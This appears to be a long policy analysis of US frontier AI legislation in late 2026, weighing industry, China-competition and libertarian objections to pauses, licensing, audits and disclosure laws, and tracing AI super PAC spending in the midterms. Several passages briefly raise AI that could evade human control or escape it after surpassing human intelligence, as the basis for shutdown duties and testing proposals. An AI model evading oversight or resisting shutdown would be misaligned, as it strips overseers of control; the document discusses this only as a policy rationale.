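Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer won re-election as Democratic leader on 1 December against Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not taken a position on such a committee.

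The outcome could affect how long developers have to wait before release. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework that calls for enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. Developers would have to wait for the audit before launching, which Illinois's yearly audit does not require. Cantwell would have less influence over the final bill if the Senate assigned AI legislation to another committee.

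Congress can investigate AI developers without Trump's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, which is sooner than most state deadlines. From January, their committees will be able to subpoena records.

#### What both parties support

| Kind of rule | Support in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports to China | House leaders of both parties |
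| A required ability to shut models down | Members of both parties, including Guthrie and Lieu |
| Incident reports and outside audits | Members of both parties; the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors |
| Government testing before release | Many Democrats and some Republicans, such as Josh Hawley; Cruz blocked one such bill |
| Preemption of state laws | The White House and some Republicans; Democrats mostly want federal rules as a minimum |
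| Licences or charters for developers | Some Democrats |
| A pause or a ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders and some Democrats |

The parties agree most on rules that would not slow American development until something went wrong. Guthrie and Lieu both rejected slowing AI down, and Guthrie argued that China would not stop. The Associated Press reports that some Republicans have joined proposals to slow development, but the best-known sponsors of a halt are on the left. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

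Federal preemption of state laws may be the hardest obstacle to a compromise. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override much state AI legislation. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with the framework. The White House's main requests concern children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, so Democrats could accept all of them and still have no rule for frontier models. If Democrats insist that states remain free to pass stricter laws, even a modest safety bill with Republican sponsors could fail because of that demand.

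## Industry objections

AI developers, investors and trade groups argue most often that slowing American companies would let China take the lead. They also argue that state laws are costly and contradictory, that safety duties would end the free release of models, and that delay would lead to avoidable deaths and slower economic growth. Companies use these arguments against measures ranging from a requirement to publish a safety report to a full pause, but most of the arguments are much stronger against a pause.

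### Losing the lead to China

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, opposed the Sanders–Casar superintelligence bill on the day its sponsors announced it. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, wrote that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". He argued that a ban would give Beijing a decisive lead in the most important technology of the coming decades without removing the risks. MeriTalk reports that Representative Brett Guthrie told a technology conference in October that even a global pause would be hard to enforce.

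The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead American companies are. Epoch AI has measured the gap using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each leading Chinese model, it calculated how much earlier an American model had reached the same score. From 2023 to the start of 2026, Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download them, while the leading American models are closed.

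The gap may have narrowed since then. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* describes Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as competing near the frontier despite far less capital and more limited access to chips. Foundation Capital is an investor arguing for open models, and "near the frontier" is an imprecise description.

The 45-day wait in the AI Safety Board bill would cut a seven-month American lead in released models to about five and a half months. The lead wouldn't keep shrinking, because the wait delays every release by the same amount. During a pause of two and a half years, Chinese developers would catch up in the first seven months if they kept their current pace. They might slow down, because they learn partly from American models and would have fewer new ones to copy. But they would still have their own staff and chips, so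 Castro's objection is strong against the superintelligence bill. It has almost no force against SB 53, which doesn't make anyone wait.

Some supporters of a pause acknowledge the problem of competition with China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

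American negotiators would have only a few months to reach an agreement with China before the United States lost its lead, whereas the first American–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons took two and a half years to negotiate. They would have to judge very early whether China was negotiating in good faith or stalling.

Congress could avoid this by passing a pause law that took effect only when China adopted a similar one. That would answer most of Castro's objection, but each side would still need a way to catch the other cheating, and the law might never take effect.

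China has shown little sign yet that it would reciprocate. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the American companies' September proposals a "Cold War tactic". Later that month the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help if one country's agents attacked computers in the other. But a mutual pause would require data centre inspections, a much bigger step than dialogue.

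Export controls are the main way to slow China without its consent. If tighter controls extended the American lead from seven months to 12, American companies could spend five extra months on safety and still be seven months ahead. Moonshot's progress suggests that the existing controls haven't kept Chinese companies far behind, though the gap might be smaller without them. Controls could make an agreement harder to reach, because they give Beijing reason to think that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back.

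### Different rules in different states

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has made the most detailed case against state AI laws. Its paper *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) counts more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025 and over 1,500 more by March 2026. Elsewhere, a16z argues that a startup has to take engineers off its main product whenever a new state law requires a change. A patchwork of laws may burden large companies, but the firm says it could "cripple Little Tech", its name for startups.

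The problem is smaller for frontier developers than the number of bills suggests, because many bills never pass and the total covers every kind of AI law. The three state frontier laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. a16z has itself recommended revenue thresholds to protect startups. Its argument applies better to state laws on uses such as hiring software, which a company with ten employees might have to follow.

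So far, none of these three laws forbids what another requires, so a company can comply with all of them by meeting the strictest version of each duty. However, New York's new office can consider additional reporting requirements, so the differences may grow.

Nobody seems to have good figures for what compliance costs. Ramaswamy and Perault admit that courts rarely see systematic data on the costs or benefits of state laws. They sensibly propose that legislators publish estimates with each bill and that companies report their costs anonymously. But the lack of data also means that the firm's claims about crippling costs rest on little evidence.

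A rough calculation suggests that developers can bear the cost of compliance. If a developer with $500 million in revenue employed 20 compliance staff at $400,000 each, it would spend $8 million, or 1.6% of revenue. Three separate teams, one for each state, would cost 4.8% of revenue. Computing for an investigation like METR's would cost about $400,000, adding less than 0.1%. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, all three teams would cost about 0.1%.

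The costs also matter in court, because a state law can be unconstitutional if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Ramaswamy and Perault point out that judges have no agreed way to decide whether, say, $3 of cost for every $1 of benefit is too much. They also object to disclosure laws that burden open-source developers in other states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork production, even though nearly all the pork came from outside the state. A developer would probably struggle to show that a few million dollars in paperwork costs clearly outweighed the benefit of a lower risk of mass casualties.

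The firm instead proposes that Congress regulate how companies develop models and that states punish harmful uses, such as fraud. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would require the developers of powerful models to disclose basic facts, including who built a model and which languages it supports. It also suggests that a federal office test models for the ability to help with weapons and to evade human control, but it mentions no power to block a model that fails. Punishing harmful use works fairly well for fraud, where the state can compensate victims afterwards, but much less well for a biological attack.

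Many state legislators reject the proposed division of labour. The Daily Upside reports that nearly 300 of them signed a letter, written by a South Carolina Republican, against efforts to curtail state AI laws. A single federal rulebook also wouldn't necessarily be more predictable. *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness*, by the startup lobbying group Engine, complains that startups suddenly lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. A federal export-control decision caused the loss, and no state law was involved.

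### Models that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Open-model developers therefore argue that duties to monitor or shut down a model amount to a ban on releasing it openly. Meta complained in 2024 that SB 1047 put unrealistic obligations on these developers. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) describes the bill as requiring "monitoring and control over downstream uses".

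This is only partly true of SB 1047's final text. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but the developer had to consider what other people might do to the model when testing it. Most of the other texts allow open releases on much the same terms as closed ones.

| Text and status in December 2026 | Could a developer release a model's weights? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Yes, with the same reports as for a closed model |
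| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes, but the systemic-risk duties still apply |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, unless the risk of critical harm was unreasonable |
| S. 2938 (introduced) | Yes, if the developer takes part in federal testing |
| S. 5061 (introduced) | Yes, 21 days after giving the NSA access |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced) | Yes, unless an emergency order forbids it |
| Superintelligence bill (introduced) | Not during the pause; afterwards only with federal approval |

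The objection is strongest against the AI Kill Switch Act, because a developer can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The bill's $500 million revenue test might exempt a model that its developer gives away, but a company that also sold access to the model could be covered. Congress could solve this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, as SB 1047 did.

A developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. This is a reason for more caution about release itself, because the developer needs to find any serious danger beforehand.

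a16z replies that powerful open models are already available from China, so restricting American ones does little to stop criminals. The US government took a similar approach in 2024, when a Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. It asked whether they added risk beyond what closed models already posed.

The availability of Chinese models is a good argument for releasing an American model that is no more capable than they are, but not for releasing one that is seven months ahead. Publishing the more advanced model would give criminals its abilities months early. It would also give the model to every Chinese developer, which conflicts with the industry's warnings about losing the lead. A law could allow for both cases by letting developers publish any model no more dangerous than those already available to download.

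Investors also worry about who will supply the world's open models. Ramaswamy and Perault estimate that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones. Foundation Capital adds that Chinese models hold nine of the top ten places on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many models. The Chinese models' share of the text American firms process there rose from under 10% in early 2025 to over 60%. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, since many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

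Ramaswamy and Perault think that early hostility from American policymakers probably slowed open development. But the restrictive proposals they list all failed, so no law stopped an American company from publishing its best model. A simpler explanation for the slowdown is that the leading companies make more money by selling access to their models than by publishing them.

### What delay would cost

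In his statement for ITIF, Castro also argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He calls the benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks speculative. The statement includes no figures for either.

Some of the benefits of existing AI are well documented. In a 2025 study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, AI helped doctors find 29% more cancers and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. But the assistant used an early language model and the screening software was a specialised system, so a pause on new frontier models would take away neither. A pause would delay the benefits of models that don't exist yet, and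 those benefits can only be forecast.

A pause would only postpone those benefits, but some patients would die waiting for them. If better models saved 100,000 lives a year once doctors had them, a 45-day delay would lead to about 12,000 deaths, and a delay of two and a half years would lead to 250,000. The longer delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by more than one in 32,000.

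Nobody can estimate such a small change in probability, so the calculation can't settle whether to pause. It does show that even a slight reduction in a very large risk could justify a pause, so calling the risks speculative isn't enough to reject one. Castro's stronger argument would be that a pause wouldn't reduce the risk at all because China would build the dangerous system anyway. The case for accepting a delay therefore depends heavily on whether other countries would also stop.

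WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company in September. The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would delay improvements to the subscriptions the plaintiffs pay for.

AI companies disagree about how much delay is worthwhile. Many technology leaders opposed the 2023 pause letter, but The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported a slower pace in September 2026. So did Musk, who had signed the letter. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, Altman said pacing did "not mean 'stopping'" but accepted that development should be slower than it could be because safety work is expensive. David Sacks replied that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought their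 unreleased models were dangerous, they could slow down themselves without asking for special treatment. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had also dissented. Smaller developers such as Cohere fear that a freeze would protect the leading companies.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation in the midterms. Leading the Future opposed rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" (quoted in Reuters, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026). Public First wanted stricter safeguards. The totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the vote.

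| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Winning candidates for Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower total of $79 million, which covers only House and Senate seats. Both sides also spent on state elections, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026), and Meta had set up its own super PACs for state races in 2025.

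The pro-regulation money also comes largely from the industry. Public First's nonprofit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's donations on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

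The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation. Other legislators may still have concluded that writing an AI law could draw millions of dollars in advertising against them.

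After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, so its success rate is a poor measure of its influence. In the competitive race where it spent the most, affiliated groups put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

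Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million, because the donations had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). His first donation had looked increasingly odd as OpenAI asked for mandatory federal safety rules. The investor Ron Conway also said he wouldn't donate again. Andreessen and Horowitz showed less sign of pulling back. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) puts their total political giving for the cycle at $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

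Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's help. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Leading the Future's supporters still have the easier task in Congress, because 41 senators can block most bills and Republicans will have 44 from January.

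## Libertarian objections

Libertarian writers would object to licensing and pauses even if China had no AI industry and compliance cost almost nothing, because they believe people shouldn't need the government's permission to create something new. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls this permissionless innovation. In R Street's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which innovators first have to ask "mother, may I".

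Permissionless innovation allows laws against fraud, negligence and other harms, but puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, write that AI policy shouldn't start by presuming that a new technology needs new government control. The data-centre moratorium falls well short of that standard because it would halt construction without evidence against any particular project. Thierer called the moratorium "an outright declaration of war on computation" in Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026).

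Five arguments support this presumption. All of them apply to licences and bans, but only some apply to disclosure laws such as SB 53.

### What officials can know in advance

Before licensing a model for release, officials have to decide whether it is safe enough. But a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list, and people discover many of them, good and bad, only by trying it, so officials will often judge wrongly. Libertarians expect them to reject too many models, because voters blame an agency for a disaster it allowed but rarely notice a benefit it prevented.

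In R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), Thierer and Neil Chilson also argued that the risks of AI in policing differ from those in music, and that the people who understand each field already work in dozens of agencies. A regulator for all uses of AI, they argued, would need the knowledge of all these people and would become "a shadow legislator" for the whole economy.

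This point is weaker against most frontier bills, which require narrower judgments. An examiner doesn't need to know about music to test whether a model guides novices through making a nerve agent. The point is stronger against broad schemes such as Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft. According to the Free State Foundation (2026), the draft combines Energy Department testing and licensing requirements with rules for chatbots and the repeal of a law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts.

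Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, found that approval modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fits frontier AI badly in several ways. Regulators would struggle to define the product, and some harms are too uncertain for anyone to assign them a probability.

But if nobody can tell in advance whether a model is dangerous, the developer can't either, and releasing it is a gamble. Trial and error works well when people can correct their mistakes, so the argument must also assume that society could recover from the worst mistake. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project also assume this uncertainty, but they worry that regulators would approve too much.

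### Aviation, medicines and nuclear power

Supporters of licensing point out that it is normal in dangerous industries. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, name air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Libertarians see some of the same industries as warnings against licensing. Their favourite example is propranolol, a heart drug. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the FDA first approved it three years after Europeans could get it, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The essay cites expert estimates that such delays kill thousands of people a year.

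| Industry | Record in favour of prior approval | Record against it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | An FDA reviewer kept thalidomide off the US market in the early 1960s; it injured about 10,000 babies elsewhere | Slow approval of heart drugs; 10 to 15 years to develop and register a typical drug |
| Aviation | No large US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025 | Five to nine years for reviews of new aircraft; approval didn't prevent two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad that killed 346 people |
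| Nuclear power | No confirmed radiation deaths among the public from a US commercial reactor | Regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012 |

The figure for aircraft reviews comes from Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026). Approval explains only part of these records. Better engines and accident investigations also made flying safer, and weak demand for electricity helped end reactor construction. The 10 to 15 years for a drug include the company's own research and trials, while the FDA's review of a finished application usually takes about a year.

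Even a one-year wait would be too long for most AI models, which "come and go in 10-15 months", according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. The 45-day wait in the AI Safety Board bill would take up 10% to 15% of that time. The precedents are therefore a strong argument against copying the FDA's timetable, but a much weaker one against a short review with a deadline.

The history of nuclear power also suggests that people who dislike heavy regulation have a reason to accept moderate rules before an accident, because legislators may overreact after one. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* supports licensing but concedes that regulators made nuclear rules excessively strict after disasters such as Chernobyl. It also cites a figure that nuclear power is about 600 times less deadly than oil for the same amount of electricity.

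### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Libertarians argue that licensing shields existing developers from new rivals, whatever its sponsors intend. A licence application costs a small company almost as much as a large one, so the small company finds it harder to afford. The licensing agency also relies on established companies for information and may come to see protecting their financial health as part of its job.

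There is good evidence for both premises. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) cites a study that found 33% fewer new apps than expected entered the European market after the EU's privacy law. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that regulators come to "identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies". Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, and helped Congress abolish it.

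Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act, for example, has a spending test that exempts almost every startup from the Act's heavier duties. The superintelligence bill apparently has no such test. Its pause would also let the leading companies keep selling their current models while a newcomer with a better one had to wait.

Kahn's example of airline deregulation is less useful against safety rules than it looks, because Congress kept the Federal Aviation Administration's safety certification when it ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares. The board had decided who could compete, whereas a safety test can let in anyone who passes.

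Companies can capture safety regulators too. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. As a result, the agency approved the plane too easily. Overly easy approval is also the main risk when AI developers choose and pay their verifiers.

### Punishing harmful uses

Many libertarians think the law should punish people who use AI to do harm and leave developers alone, since it is the user who chooses to do harm. A model that explains chemistry, for example, can help a student as well as a poisoner. Thierer and Chilson note that agencies can already recall defective products and pursue deceptive companies. Developers also want to avoid lawsuits and lost customers, so they have a reason to build safe products even if no licence is required.

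Liability works well when the victims can sue someone who is able to pay, but it fails for the largest harms. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the loss at $13 million a life would be $130 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. A company worth $1 trillion could pay less than 1% of that, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it far less than the harm warrants. The threat of prison also does little to deter a terrorist who expects to die.

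*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) observes that governments usually regulate after a catastrophe, as when the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after a mid-air collision in 1956. It argues that this pattern could be fatal with AI that exceeds human intelligence, because there might be nobody left who could respond. This argument assumes that such AI is possible and would escape control, but the narrower claim that money can't compensate the dead holds without that assumption.

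A law that punishes only outside users also fails to address dangers inside the company. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from developers' internal use of their models. She was arguing against barriers to release, which wouldn't address those risks either and would keep advanced models hidden from the public for longer.

### Enforcement and the power of the state

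A pause works only if nobody can secretly train a model. The government would therefore need to know who owns large numbers of chips and how they use them, and would need the power to stop prohibited training. Libertarians fear that officials would keep these powers after the pause ended and use them for other purposes.

Some supporters of a ban accept the need for monitoring. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* calls for a treaty against superintelligence, verified by international monitoring of data-centre computing. At first, inspectors might only have to visit a few dozen large sites. But if researchers kept halving the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that now takes 10^25 operations to train would need about 1/180 as many after five years. Many more companies and universities could then train one, and inspectors would have to monitor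 them all. The objection to monitoring is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause of a year or two.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, argues that if developers needed a licence to earn revenue, an administration could extract concessions from them, including over what their models may output. As an example from broadcasting, R Street reports that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened stations' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

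The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 made these fears more concrete. OpenAI also delayed a model after a reported White House request. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the government had created "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño, who works at Cato, dislikes FDA-style approval but thinks it would at least offer published reasons and a chance to appeal.

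He concludes that Congress should pass a law with clear limits. The think tank LawAI reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that officials who lack a suitable power tend to improvise with laws written for something else. The incident therefore supports restraining the executive branch, but not going without a frontier AI law. A statute could require a judge's approval and published grounds for each order, and it could expire after a few years. A president could still abuse it, but a developer would have more to rely on in court than Anthropic had in June.

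### Whether a model is speech

The Cato Institute argues that "AI tools are speech" because they express their developers' choices and help users express themselves. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to publish and receive information, and courts usually strike down laws that require permission to speak, known as prior restraints. If Cato is right, requiring a licence to release a model would resemble requiring one to publish a book.

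Courts have only partly accepted that code is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a government licence to export his encryption program. He won in a federal appeals court in 1999, but that court withdrew its decision before rehearing the case, so the ruling isn't binding. Two other appeals courts found soon after that code can be protected speech, but that the government may regulate what the code does. One of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

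The most recent ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, is narrower. The company Defense Distributed challenged a New Jersey law that restricts the distribution of computer files for 3D-printed guns. In February 2026 a unanimous appeals court rejected the claim in an opinion by Krause (2026). The court held that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code" without any actual or intended expressive use, as quoted in Bearing Arms' *Third Circuit Code Is Speech Just Not for Guns* (2026). It found that the company hadn't shown its files were expressive. In August the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Defense Distributed, 2026).

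The First Amendment may protect some parts of a frontier model and not others. Mark and Scher, whose paper favours regulation, think it probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and text that people use a model to produce. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, because those are machine instructions that no human can read. A developer would reply that the weights' whole function is to produce language. No appeals court has settled the point.

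Even if the weights were speech, licensing might survive. The Supreme Court held in 1965 that film censors could require advance approval if they decided quickly and a court promptly reviewed any refusal. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply a similar test to AI. S. 2938 would be vulnerable because it sets no deadline for finishing the tests. The FRONTIER Act is less vulnerable because a developer could bring a constitutional claim as soon as it received a provisional order. A pause on all training above a threshold would be harder to defend than an order against one dangerous model, because it would also stop many harmless ones.

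### Which objections apply to disclosure laws

The free-speech argument may be easier to use against SB 53 than against a licensing requirement. SB 53 forces companies to write and publish safety reports, which are plainly speech, whereas a court might doubt that a model's weights are speech.

The main test case concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Lawfare notes he still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI has appealed. In a July brief, *XAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), defenders of the law argued for the lenient test courts apply to factual statements about a product.

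SB 53 is a slightly harder case because a company's view of its catastrophic risks is partly an opinion. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked California from requiring social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and other disputed categories. California would argue that a report on tests for weapons knowledge is much closer to a product warning.

The knowledge argument applies to some audits. Thierer and Chilson warn of a "transparency trap", in which auditors have to rank values such as privacy and safety, though no ranking is scientifically correct. They add that developers change their systems so often that an audit may be out of date before it is finished. Illinois avoids most of the first problem because its auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own framework. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would have to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic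 risk, which is the kind of judgment Thierer and Chilson distrust.

Cato has a related worry about the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. It thinks the draft's audits and disclosures could push developers to block lawful speech in order to look safe, and it suggests limiting the duties to a list of catastrophic harms. According to another essay in Lawfare, laws such as SB 53 tend to become permanent if they have no expiry date. Legislators could address both objections and still require disclosure.

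The other objections hardly apply to SB 53, which gives officials no power to stop a model and exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties. People who want to punish harm after it happens should arguably welcome disclosure, because it would help victims prove what a developer knew.

### The right to compute

Libertarians also have their own legislative agenda. Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, which MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes as the first law of its kind. Its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had earlier passed a law to protect Bitcoin miners.

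Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard is called strict scrutiny, the hardest test a government can face in court. The legislature based the law on the rights to property and free expression in Montana's constitution.

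A state ban on training above 10^25 operations would probably fail this test unless Montana could show that no milder rule would prevent the danger. A disclosure rule would have a better chance, since a company could keep using its computers while it wrote the report. The Act requires a risk management policy where an AI system controls critical infrastructure, according to Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

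The Act can't bind Congress or California, and Montana's own legislature can amend it, so for frontier developers it is mostly a statement of principle. It might matter more to data centres if courts applied it to local construction bans. That would divide libertarians, because Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute defended local control of land use when he criticised the Sanders moratorium in Reason.

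### Frontier rules with support from the free-market side

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, opposes requiring approval before models are released but supports testing them. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argued that the June executive order had created a mandatory licensing system that was called voluntary. He and Frazier had proposed that developers voluntarily let government experts "kick the tires" of new models, according to Lawfare.

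The Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is a senior fellow, supports the FRONTIER Act. It approves of the bill's reliance on private verifiers instead of detailed technical standards written into law. This approach borrows from Thierer's case for markets, since competing verifiers could try different methods and learn which ones work.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, reject leaving frontier AI to existing law and the market. They propose that governments start with measures that greatly improve safety but do little to hinder innovation, and keep open the option of stricter rules. A libertarian could accept many of these measures, but would want to know who decides when stricter rules are needed and how those rules would end.
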